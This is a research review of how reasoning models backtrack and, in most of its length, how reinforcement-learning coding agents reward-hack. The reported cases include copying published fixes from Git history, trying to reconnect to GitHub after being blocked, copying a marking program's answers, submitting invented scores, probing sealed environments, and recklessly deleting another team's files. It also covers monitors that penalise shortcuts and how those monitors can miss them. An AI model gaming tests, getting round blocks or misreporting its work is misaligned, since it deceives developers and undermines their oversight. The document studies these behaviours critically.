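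The same word can introduce different reasoning steps, even within one model. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, looked at a model's activations just before "wait" and found a small set of recurring patterns that make the word more or less likely. Different patterns led to different continuations, such as restarting from the beginning, recalling prior knowledge, expressing uncertainty or double-checking.

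A behaviour can also persist when a model cannot use the word that usually marks it. *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!* (2025) describes a method that prevents a model from writing "wait", "hmm", "alternatively" and similar words. The researchers chose the most frequent such words in 32 runs of Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B. Responses became shorter and performance stayed acceptable. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports a similar result from suppressing "wait" only where the model gave it a low probability. The model then used other words to introduce the reflections it still needed, so banning a word is a poor test of whether reconsidering helps.

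### How often a second look changes the answer

In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) examined every point at which a model states an answer and could plausibly stop. They tested three 32-billion-parameter models: Qwen3, Olmo 3 and a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. The questions covered mathematics, science and general knowledge. Between 84% and 89% of responses contained only one distinct answer, which the model stated five to nine times on average, so rechecking usually left the answer unchanged.

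Confirming a correct answer can still be useful, but stating it a fifth time probably adds little. *First Try Matters* (2025) also finds that the first answer largely determines the result, and that models reflect more on easier problems than on harder ones. Reflection may help more as training material. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes research in which training on reflective examples improved a model's first attempts.

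Models sometimes reach a correct answer, reflect on it unnecessarily and change it to a wrong one. Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, calls this an "Oops Moment" and saw it while applying zero-RL to Qwen2.5-32B. In one example the model had the right answer, wrote "Wait, let me double check...", introduced a mistaken condition about "non-isomorphic cycle graphs" and changed its answer to 15. Sea AI Lab had already seen Qwen2.5-Math-7B make the same kind of mistake before any reinforcement learning, so the reward need not be the cause.

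Another approach is to estimate how much each step in the working affects the final answer. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) does this for eleven models with 1.5 billion to 1.1 trillion parameters. More than 30% of the steps that Moonshot's Kimi-K2.6 wrote on MATH problems had almost no influence. Removing the least influential half of the steps largely preserved performance. All the models mixed steps that had almost no influence with steps that did affect the answer, so a step that looks like reflection may be of either kind.

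### Removing the signal that drives backtracking

*Backtracking is Decorative*, a 2026 conference paper, tests backtracking more directly by intervening inside the network. It finds that a model settles on a change of course before it writes "Wait" or "Actually". *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* likewise finds that a model's activations predict upcoming backtracking better than features of its text do. In the *Backtracking is Decorative* experiments, removing the internal signal that drives the change reduced backtracking by roughly half and left accuracy unchanged. This held in several model families, for mathematics and for other kinds of reasoning. The paper concludes that backtracking is not part of how reinforcement learning improves reasoning.

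Because this is an intervention, the difficulty of the problems can't explain the result. But half of the backtracking remained, and it may have been the useful half. Removing all backtracking could also change individual answers without changing average accuracy, for example if backtracking repaired 3% of answers and spoiled another 3%. The result is strong evidence that much backtracking is unnecessary, but weaker evidence that all of it is.

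In one model, the researchers mapped the whole backtracking process and divided it into four parts. Three were already present in the base model: a sensor, an evaluator that assesses whether the working is on the right track, and an actuator that produces the interrupting word. This fits Ward and colleagues' finding that a Llama base model already represents something that precedes backtracking. Reinforcement learning added the fourth part, a gate that combines the sensor with the evaluator. It combines them differently in different subjects, so even within one model backtracking may not always respond to the same thing.

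### Deleting a dead end and inserting a check

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) reports that deleting a failed line of reasoning from a partly finished response, then letting the model continue, raised the chance of a right answer by roughly 8–14% in both models tested. Replacing the failed part with a short summary also helped, but less. The researchers infer that a failed attempt keeps influencing a model after the model abandons it. Backtracking is therefore less effective in a language model than in an idealised search, where a solver that returns to its last good step loses only time.

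The experiment doesn't show that the model would have done better without backtracking. Deleting the whole branch removes the original mistake as well as the backtracking. To test the effect of backtracking alone, researchers would have to leave the mistake in place and stop the model from abandoning it.

*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) comes closer to showing a benefit. A base model wrote the solution, and a reasoning model took over for a few tokens where needed. Tokens that plan the next step made up 1.9% of the base model's text but a third of the takeovers, and the takeovers often took the form of a brief check. In one example, the base model lost track of an ambiguous clause in the question. The reasoning model inserted a short check that settled the meaning, and the base model then did the arithmetic. The reasoning model supplied both the content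 and the timing of the check, so the benefit may come partly from its better understanding of the question.

### Why comparisons of accuracy mislead

Differences in difficulty distort comparisons of responses with and without backtracking, just as they distort comparisons of long and short ones, because a model is more likely to backtrack when a problem gives it trouble. Suppose that backtracking raises the success rate by 10 percentage points on every problem, from 80% to 90% on easy ones and from 20% to 30% on hard ones. A model attempts 100 of each and backtracks on 10 easy problems and 60 hard ones. Its success rates are then

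$$\frac{9+18}{70} \approx 39\% \text{ with backtracking}, \qquad \frac{72+8}{130} \approx 62\% \text{ without}.$$

Backtracking looks harmful although it helps everywhere.

This problem affects the best-known figures in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026). They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics, cryptic crosswords and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding vehicles out of a crowded grid. They also trained two larger models on mathematics alone. They sampled 1,043,200 responses throughout training, and GPT-4o marked those in which the model changed strategy partway through. These made up 6.31% of the total and did not become more common with training. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was correct in 2.57% of responses with a change of strategy and 16.44% of those without one.

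| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Responses with a shift | Accuracy with a shift | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosswords | 1.2% | 20.1% | 9.6% |
| Mathematics | 2.6% | 14.4% | 32.7% |
| Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

About 83% of the responses with a shift came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved with or without a shift. The pooled gap therefore mostly reflects which tasks the shifts occurred in. In mathematics alone the gap is 18 points, and it narrows to about 8 when d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compare attempts at the same problem. The advantage in crosswords also shrinks, and what remains could be due to chance.

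Even the remaining 8 points may not be harm caused by changing course. Among attempts at the same problem, a model is more likely to change course in one that has already gone wrong, and such an attempt is more likely to fail anyway.

These models were also small, and training improved their mathematics scores by only 4 to 8 points. R1 changed strategy in about 5% of its responses, but it solved only about 53% of the MATH-500 problems in this test. Kou and colleagues measured a score of 89.5% on the same problems for a smaller model fine-tuned on R1's output, so the test conditions probably kept R1 from reasoning as it normally does.

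D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro triggered reconsideration themselves by running each question again with an added instruction that began "Wait, we need to reconsider". Accuracy in mathematics rose by 8.4 points, with 50,574 wrong answers becoming right and 23,500 right ones becoming wrong. In crosswords, the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The instruction also told the model to think step by step, so reconsideration may not account for all of the improvement.

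### The same act, worth more in one model than another

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned ones. The study covered 15 models of 3 to 9 billion parameters, from seven families, and used GPT-4o to label nine behaviours in 15,282 responses. Self-correction appeared in 21–55% of the reasoning models' responses and in 3–15% of the others'. In every family, the reasoning models also expressed doubt and tested alternatives much more often. The behaviours most strongly associated with correct answers, such as matching confidence to the strength of the argument, were about equally common in both groups.

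That last association is probably inflated, because GPT-4o had the correct answer when it labelled the responses. Of the text-only responses it marked as having well-matched confidence, 99.6% were correct, so the label may do little more than record that the answer was right.

To control for difficulty, the team sampled eight responses to each of 250 MATH-500 problems from a reasoning version and an instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B. On the same problem, responses in which the reasoning version corrected itself were 27 points more accurate than those in which it did not. For the instruction-tuned version, the difference was only 8 points. Expressing doubt was unrelated to accuracy in the reasoning version and associated with slightly lower accuracy in the instruction-tuned version.

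The 27-point advantage doesn't necessarily contradict the 8-point disadvantage that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found on the same benchmark, because the two studies counted different behaviours. Nyandwi and colleagues counted any correction of an earlier step, while d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro counted changes of strategy. Correcting an arithmetic slip is a better sign of eventual success than abandoning a whole method. The models also differed in ability, and a judge that knows the answer may be more likely to call a revision a correction when it leads to the right answer.

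The benefit also depends on the task. Nyandwi and colleagues measured how often a response with at least one flaw in its reasoning still reached the right answer. On MATH-500, the reasoning models did so 40.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned models 17.8%. On a logic test, the reasoning models did so less often than the instruction-tuned models, 11.1% against 24.5%.

*Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!*, a 2026 study, varied whether models could backtrack while solving the same spatial puzzles. Allowing them to take back moves raised the accuracy of several weaker models by 1.1 to 2.7 points and lowered that of stronger ones by 1.8 to 5.8. With backtracking allowed, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B finished more puzzles but solved fewer correctly.

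When a model backtracks may also matter. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) found bursts of backtracking, by one fairly strict definition, in 77–80% of correct responses to AIME 2024 problems and 98–99% of wrong ones. The first burst typically came earlier in correct responses, after about 2,500 words instead of 3,500. Early revision may be more useful than late revision, but correct responses may also be shorter, which would leave less room for a late burst.

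### Backtracking in quantum field theory

The most suggestive evidence that reinforcement learning makes backtracking more useful comes from *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (Woodward, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's output. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning and another on correct solutions by a different Qwen model. They then sampled 100 responses to each of 80 problems and counted phrases that signal an explicit correction, such as "Let me recalculate".

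| Corrections per response | All | Correct responses | Incorrect responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 24.2 | 12.9 | 31.4 |
| After reinforcement learning | 23.9 | 20.6 | 27.7 |
| After fine-tuning on solutions | 14.4 | 10.4 | 19.9 |

Reinforcement learning left the total number of corrections almost unchanged, but successful responses now contained many more of them and failed responses somewhat fewer. Woodward and colleagues conclude that the model redirects its backtracking towards problems it can solve.

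This pattern could also arise because accuracy rose from about 39% to 54%, so the correct responses after training include some that would have failed before. If the model had backtracked as before and only its success rate had changed, those newly successful responses would have needed to average more than 40 corrections, while a typical failure had 31. New successes are therefore unlikely to explain the whole shift, but they could explain part of it. On the problems that improved most, factual errors fell from 0.59 to 0.37 per failed response, so some long attempts may have succeeded because the model recalled the physics better.

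Correct responses also grew by half, from 3,594 to 5,399 tokens, so their corrections per 1,000 tokens rose only from about 3.6 to 3.8. Comparing responses to the same problem before and after training would show how much the model's use of backtracking changed.

The copy trained on solutions corrected itself least but scored highest, at 58%, on the synthetic problems that resembled its training data. The copy trained by reinforcement learning did better on problems adapted from textbooks and research papers. Higher accuracy evidently does not require more backtracking, at least on familiar kinds of problem.

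### Similarity inside the networks

Models could also reach similar-looking reasoning through different internal computation. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, gave 800 problems to 16 instruction-tuned models from eight families and compared their activations. Their main measure, centred kernel alignment, asks whether two models treat the same problems as similar to one another. If each row of $X$ and $Y$ holds one model's activations for one problem, with the averages subtracted, then

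$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a score of 1 means that the two models arrange the problems in the same pattern.

Usama and Chang divided each network at the layer where a simple classifier could first predict whether the model would answer correctly. Similarity between the models averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models encode questions alike but then process them differently.

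Much of the high similarity score for the early layers must come from the shared architecture and the questions themselves, because untrained networks with random weights scored 0.864 in a separate comparison, while trained ones scored only 0.612. Usama and Chang took their measurements at the last token of the question, before the models wrote any working, so the low score for the late layers is weak evidence about whether reasoning models use similar computation when they check an answer.

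Mathematics was a partial exception. Models were more alike there on problems that most of them got right (0.89, compared with 0.76 on problems that most got wrong), whereas the reverse was true in the other three subjects. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to compute in similar ways. Their suggestion fits the task-structure explanation, but they made it after seeing the result. The exception also concerns only the difference between easy and hard problems, so it does not show that the late layers agree in mathematics.

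*Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) tracks activations as models reason about block-stacking puzzles in which the moves have misleading names. "Pick up" might be called "attack", for example. As QwQ-32B worked, its activations for the same move under different names grew more alike, and this similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. Adding these later activations early in new attempts raised accuracy by up to 1.8 points on average, so they help the model solve the puzzles.

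The same pattern appeared in three other reasoning models, from DeepSeek, Nvidia and ByteDance. It also appeared in two base models, including the one QwQ was trained from, when given QwQ's reasoning text. Reinforcement learning therefore did not create the pattern, although reasoning models produce the long reasoning that allows it to develop. The pattern does not guarantee success either, since QwQ solved 35% of one version of the puzzles and DeepSeek's model solved only 8%. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested cause and effect only in QwQ.

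Confidence is a closer candidate for a shared mechanism of backtracking. Cheng and colleagues asked their three models to rate their confidence each time they stated an answer, and built a steering vector from the difference between high and low ratings. Adding the vector made each model less likely to backtrack, and subtracting it made each more likely to. When the vector was applied from the middle of a response onwards, adding it led to about four fewer restatements of the answer and subtracting it led to about five more, with little effect on accuracy.

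So low confidence can cause backtracking in all three models. But Cheng and colleagues built a separate vector for each model and did not test whether the models compute confidence in the same way. The models are also related, since two descend from Qwen base models and Olmo 3 was trained on reasoning traces.

### How far the convergence goes

Models trained separately by reinforcement learning have not converged on the same words. Nearly all of Kou and colleagues' zero-RL models hardly ever wrote "wait". There is better evidence that separately trained models share behaviours. Studies by Nyandwi and colleagues and by Zeng and colleagues found more self-correction or checking in trained models from several families, though both relied on GPT-4o to label the behaviours.

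Across models, rechecking usually leaves the answer unchanged. When it does change the answer, the benefit varies with the model and the task. Olmo 3 writes "wait" more often after planted errors than after correct steps, but nobody has run that test across many separately trained models.

A shared mechanism remains unproven. A direct test would be to translate the signal that triggers backtracking in one model into the activations of another model with different ancestors, then check whether the second model backtracks at the same kinds of mistake.

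## Do separately trained models find the same ways to cheat the reward?

A reward for correct results also rewards any trick that makes a result look correct. If separately trained models check their work because checking earns reward, they should also learn the same tricks for earning it, including ones no developer wanted.

Suppose a model must write a program that checks whether a year is a leap year, and the tests cover only 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024. A program that returns "yes" for 2000 and 2024 and "no" for every other year passes all four tests but gets 2028 wrong. The model still earns the full reward, so training reinforces this program as strongly as a correct one. Earning a high reward by exploiting a flaw in the measure of success, instead of doing the intended task, is called reward hacking. NIST, the US standards agency, warns developers who use reinforcement learning that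 models can converge on such unintended solutions.

The leap-year trick works on only one task. An exploit that works on thousands of tasks is a better test of whether models converge, and coding tasks built from public software projects often allow one.

### The fix left in the repository

Developers build such a task from a bug that someone has already fixed in an open-source project. They restore the project to the version just before the fix and give it to the model with a description of the bug. The model earns its reward if the project then passes a set of tests, some of which fail without the fix. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark for coding models, consists of tasks of this kind.

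Most of these projects use Git, which stores every saved version of the code in the project's repository. Restoring an earlier version does not delete the later ones. Unless the developers remove those later versions, a model can find the published fix in them and copy it instead of repairing the bug.

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) notes that the official SWE-bench environments had this flaw. Xiaomi trained Alibaba's Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning in uncorrected environments and found that the model tried to search the history more often as training went on. But Xiaomi counted keywords, which measures searches rather than successful copying. Some of those searches may have been legitimate, since programmers often read a project's history to learn why the code looks as it does. The count could also have risen because the model took more steps per task, just as counts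 of "wait" can rise with response length.

Deleting the later history leaves another copy of the answer online. Alibaba's developers had removed the later versions and the repository's links to the original project. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how, in later stages of reinforcement learning, the model tried to reconnect its copy to GitHub, the website that hosts the original, or to download the project or its history again. The team attributes these new methods to the model's growing capability, but the online copy had also become the best remaining source of the answer.

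The team blocked any action that combined the project's web address with a download tool, and told the model that the action was prohibited. It could not disconnect the network entirely, because honest work sometimes requires installing software or reading documentation. After inspecting runs by hand, the team concluded that the hacking had effectively stopped. With the block in place, the model's average number of steps per task rose from 50 to 130 during training.

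### How much the shortcut pays

In *Maco-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Huawei report seeing the same exploit while training Qwen models on a mixture of coding and office tasks. On a task from Django, a web framework, a model retrieved the published fix from the project's history, applied it and then checked the result.

They give figures for a related exploit, in tasks that asked for a new feature when a finished version of the code was still elsewhere on the machine. In one early run, the model copied such code in 12.33% of all attempts at these tasks and in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. An attempt with copying was therefore

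$$\frac{0.4284/0.1233}{0.5716/0.8767} \approx 5.3$$

times as likely to earn a reward as an attempt without it.

The advantage is that large only when the tasks are hard. If copying succeeds 90% of the time, it adds 85 percentage points to the success rate when honest work succeeds 5% of the time, but nothing when honest work also succeeds 90% of the time. On a hard task, a copied answer may also be the only success in its group, and GRPO reinforces a lone success especially strongly.

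The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) shows how the payoff changes once developers have closed the obvious leaks. The team had removed later versions from the repositories and disconnected the network for tasks that did not need it. It then reviewed attempts by an internal model, Qwen-Turbo, which passed the tests 60.0% of the time. The model mined the repository's history in 21.1% of attempts and passed in 56.6% of those. It retrieved an existing solution in only 4.3% of attempts but passed in 72.3% of those. Searching a history that no longer held the answer brought no visible benefit, whereas finding an actual solution did. (If the model looked for solutions mainly when a task was hard, as models tend to backtrack mainly on hard problems, the comparison understates the benefit.)

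The team also trained a version of Qwen-Turbo with a monitor that reviewed each attempt and penalised steps that took shortcuts. The table gives averages over three versions of SWE-bench. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as hacking | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passed the tests and flagged | 28.6% | 0.6% |
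| Passed the tests and not flagged | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model that hacked had better test results, but a growing share of successes in the run trained without the monitor relied on flagged shortcuts. The rate of unflagged successes fell sharply late in that run. Because the same monitor was used both to train the model and to measure the result, any shortcut it missed would count as a legitimate success. The team tried to limit this problem by using another model to look for new shortcuts and adding them to the monitor's list as training went on.

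### A case outside the Qwen family

Three groups reported the runs described so far, but all the runs trained Qwen models. That shared origin could explain part of the similarity, as it could for the early reproductions of R1-Zero. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (October 2026) provides more independent evidence because the company pretrained these models itself.

Xiaomi describes a recurring failure in its repair tasks, in which the model copies a published fix, and gives examples from five open-source projects. In one, the model installed a newer release of the software it was supposed to repair and read how the developers had solved the problem. In others it downloaded the current version of a file or of the whole project, or read the online discussion of the bug. The model usually wrote down its intention first, for example to check whether a more recent fix existed.

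Xiaomi cleaned the environments, cut off network access and set the reward to zero for any attempt that a grader confirmed as a hack. It also had a separate agent attack the environments until the agent could no longer find an exploit. In the final training run, confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts. The attacking agent found many exploits that Xiaomi had not seen in training, so looking up the fix was far from the only way to cheat. A lack of alternatives therefore doesn't fully explain why models from different developers look up the fix.

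### Nine models in a sealed environment

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether finished models look for the answer even when it is not there. Gui ran nine models, none of them Qwen models, on 20 tasks from the Linux operating system, the video software FFmpeg and the LLVM compiler project. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and eight from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Xiaomi, MiniMax and Z.ai.

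Gui deleted all later versions, blocked the network and gave every model the same tools and instructions. The models could read the code and propose a fix but could not change anything. Each attempted every task three times, for 540 runs in total.

By Gui's definition, a model cheats when it goes after information from later than the version it received, or information that contains the answer itself. There are three levels of severity:

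- **Low:** looking for later changes through the repository's ordinary records.
- **High:** searching Git's internal storage, where changes can survive after their names have gone.
- **Critical:** leaving the repository to search the rest of the machine for a newer copy or the hidden tests, or probing the limits of the sealed environment.

Gui counts a routine look through the full history as honest, even if it happens to reveal later changes. Reproducing a fix from memory is also honest by this standard, since the model already knew the fix when the run began. Xiaomi's keyword count for Qwen3-32B therefore includes some behaviour that Gui would not call cheating.

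Nearly every model searched for the answer, but they differed widely in how often they did so and how far they went. Both MiniMax models searched on nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. By Gui's standard, Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 didn't cheat on any of those ten tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 didn't cheat on any of the 20. MiMo-V2.6-Flash searched on four of the ten, although Xiaomi had kept confirmed hacks below 2% in training. The two figures are compatible because Xiaomi counted attempts that depended on a leaked answer, while Gui counted attempts to find one.

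Most searches for an existing fix began after honest work had stalled, and they tended to go in the same order, first through the ordinary Git history, then Git's internal storage, then the rest of the machine. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, working on a Linux bug that depended on the timing of two operations, reasoned that benchmarks often copy a whole project and rewind it, so the fix might still be in the copy. It searched all three places, tried the network, and then wrote a plan based on its own analysis. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash recalled that FFmpeg's developers had fixed the bug in its task. It tried twice to download the corrected code, the second time in case the first failure was a fluke, and then worked out its own fix.

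The shared order is weaker evidence of similar training than it first appears. Git keeps old versions in only a few places, and anyone looking for a fix would probably start with the easiest one to check. The task-structure explanation predicts this kind of similarity, since Git limits where a model can look.

Gui also found that the models searched mostly on harder tasks, with difficulty measured by how much the reward varied between attempts. Only two of the eight other models searched on a task about a text editor's settings, where the reward varied relatively little (a standard deviation of 0.698). Seven searched on a task about debugging information, where it varied most (1.025). No model searched when asked to correct an email address in a copyright notice. But this measure is highest when a model succeeds on about half its attempts and low for tasks that models always fail, so the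 result applies to tasks at the edge of what the models can do and may not hold for tasks well beyond it.

### A learned shortcut or a programmer's habit?

Gui argues that the searching is a shortcut models learned in reinforcement learning environments that leaked the answer, not a sign of intelligence. This would explain why they keep searching when there is nothing to find. Qwen-Turbo's continued mining of cleaned repositories is consistent with this explanation.

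Gui examined only finished models and did not compare any model before and after training in leaky environments. The shortcuts could also come from human writing. Programmers who find a bug in an old version of some software often look up how a later version fixed it, which is usually sensible outside a test. Models could have picked up this habit from text about programming and applied it where the developers meant to rule it out. Gui cites audits of other models in which shortcuts were less common when prompts named the forbidden routes, so models may take at least some shortcuts because they misunderstand the rules.

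The clean result for Claude Opus 4.8 may also be specific to Gui's environment. In June 2026 the coding-tool company Cursor had a model check 731 runs by Opus 4.8 at a high effort setting for cases where Opus had retrieved the known answer. According to Gui, Cursor concluded that one frontier model had recovered the published fix in most of its successful runs. If that model was Opus 4.8, it retrieved answers on public tasks where they were available but did not search for them in Gui's sealed environment.

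### Is reinforcement learning the cause?

The best-known comparison of models with different training is *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026), which gave 13 finished models tasks that they could solve honestly or by taking a shortcut. One task was to extract certain records from a large log file. OpenAI's o3 found the marking program's file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps, whereas the honest method takes about eight. Another task was to train a small model and report its accuracy. R1-Zero read the program that would check its submission, inferred that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted invented scores with an empty file.

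DeepSeek-V3, the company's ordinary assistant, exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9%. The 95% confidence intervals (0.1–2.6% and 10.0–18.5%) are far apart, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. These rates correspond to about 2 exploits for V3 and 38 for R1-Zero, each out of 275 scored results. Thaman reports that the gap appeared in all four kinds of task. But V3's rates for each kind are 0.4% to 0.8%, and even a single exploit in 60 steps would give 1.7%, so the sample seems too small to support them.

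DeepSeek trained both models from the same base model, so the gap must come from later training, not the pretraining text. The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because V3 also had extensive supervised fine-tuning and R1-Zero had none. Examples of good replies may have taught V3 to do tasks as intended, in which case part of the gap comes from fine-tuning removing hacks rather than reinforcement learning adding them. Thaman therefore calls the comparison observational. A better test would be to give V3 further reinforcement learning and measure it again.

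R1-Zero's training also makes a simple version of Gui's explanation harder to apply here. DeepSeek rewarded the model for its answers to questions, not for long tasks where it could access files and marking programs, so it had probably never practised these exploits. If reinforcement learning did cause them, it must have taught the model something more general than a particular trick.

Among OpenAI's and Google's models, too, those trained with more emphasis on reinforcement learning for reasoning hacked more often, though two Claude models never hacked on the standard tasks. Thaman then made the tasks harder but left the shortcuts unchanged. Successful honest solutions now took a median of 23 steps instead of 12, and all 13 models hacked more. V3's rate rose to 3.9% and R1-Zero's to 22.3%, so R1-Zero's rate was about 6 times V3's, down from about 23 times. As in Gui's study, hacking depended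 on the difficulty of the honest work as well as the model's training.

Outside testers had seen reward hacking in models from several developers by mid-2025. That June, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. According to Gui, it described models that found leaked solutions in the information accompanying a task and copied the marking program's answers. Thaman names o3 as one of METR's cases and cites a separate METR evaluation in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet behaved similarly. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) lists later examples. In one, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which benchmark it was taking and tried to recover the answer key, succeeding in 2 of 18 documented runs. Like the models that searched repositories, these models tried to find the answer instead of deriving it, although they looked for different files.

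Testing finished models shows that hacking is widespread, but only observations during training can show a reward strengthening it.

| Source | Models | Behaviour | Seen to grow during training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi, MiMo-V2-Flash report | Qwen3-32B | Searching the history | Yes, by keyword count |
| Qwen Team, Qwen3-Coder-Next report | Qwen3-Coder-Next | New routes to the online fix | Yes, in later stages |
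| Qwen Team, *The Verification Horizon* | Qwen-Turbo | Successes that used shortcuts | Yes, without the monitor |
| Xiaomi, *MiMo-V2.6* | MiMo-V2.6 | Copying published fixes | Seen in training, then held below 2% |
| Zhang and colleagues, *Maco-RL* | Qwen | Copying from history and leftover code | Seen in training, no trend reported |
| Gui | Nine finished models | Searching for the answer | Not tested |
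| Thaman | 13 finished models | Various shortcuts | Not tested |
| METR, June 2025 | o3 and others | Copying leaked answers | Not tested |

All three cases in which the exploit became more common come from Qwen models. The models from other families also use it, but this does not show that reinforcement learning made it more common in them.

The Qwen Team's runs with and without a monitor are the best evidence about what causes hacking, because the monitor changed whether shortcuts were rewarded and the rate of hacking changed with it. The runs do not show where the first attempts came from. A flaw in the reward is also not always enough to produce hacking. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers built about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit and found it harder than they expected to train models to hack with reinforcement learning.

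## Why do some models cheat in the same way and others hardly at all?

Models facing the same flaw in scoring cheat at very different rates, which suggests that the flaw alone is not enough to make a model cheat. On 1 December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison that tests how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. The table combines results from the tracker with others from *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, a news summary based on TechCrunch's reporting.

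| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Gray Swan counts it as cheating when an agent tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free space in a shared store of build files and deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. Some of what the test counts as cheating is therefore closer to recklessness than to exploiting a flawed reward.

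A model that always cheated in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%, so a single scenario may explain the gap between the OpenAI and Anthropic models, but not the gap between those models and the ones at the bottom of the table. Gemini 3.8 Flash must have cheated in at least 16 scenarios to average 62.8%, and Grok 4.7 must have cheated in at least 13, so they cheated in at least four of the same scenarios. The averages don't show whether they used the same trick in those scenarios.

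A second comparison gives a similar order but different rates. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports rates of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, 75% for Gemini and DeepSeek, and 78% for Grok on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs* tested OpenAI and Anthropic models in four scenarios and found that small changes to the prompt had large effects. A single rate therefore describes a model poorly, though a gap as wide as the one between Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok probably reflects a real difference.

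Separately trained models might cheat in the same way because a task has a loophole that any optimiser would find, because they trained in the same or similarly flawed environments, or because they had already learned the trick from text or earlier training. Some might cheat more than others because their developers took different steps to prevent it.

### One loophole, open to every model

Coding benchmarks tend to have the same weaknesses. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts past incidents into eight recurring kinds of flaw and uses coding agents to search benchmarks for them. According to *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026), that search found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks.

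Rajan also asked two Claude models to attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. An attack succeeded if the proposed repair passed the tests but behaved differently from the published fix. The older model, Sonnet 4, succeeded on 22.4% of tasks, and Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8%. One successful attack looked up which test was running and skipped the faulty code only during that test. Some of the differences are harmless, so the 57.8% figure overstates the number of useful exploits. Sonnet 5.5's repair failed on a case described in the bug report on only 21.8% of tasks. Still, a more capable model evidently finds more gaps in the same tests, so models should have more exploits in common as they improve.

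But models given the same loophole don't all use it. The startup Datacurve showed this in May 2026 by measuring how often models copied the published fix from a project's history. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that Datacurve used 30 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a harder relative of SWE-bench whose copies of each project still contained that history. Each model attempted every task three times, and a language model reviewed the results. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 each copied the fix in more than 12% of their reviewed runs. Such copying accounted for about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. The rate was around 1% for Gemini models, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 never copied the fix.

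With about 90 runs per model, 12% is around 11 runs and 1% is one run. A model that never cheats in 90 independent runs could still have a true rate of up to about 3%, and three attempts at the same task are not fully independent. The data are therefore enough to distinguish Claude from GPT, but not GPT from Gemini.

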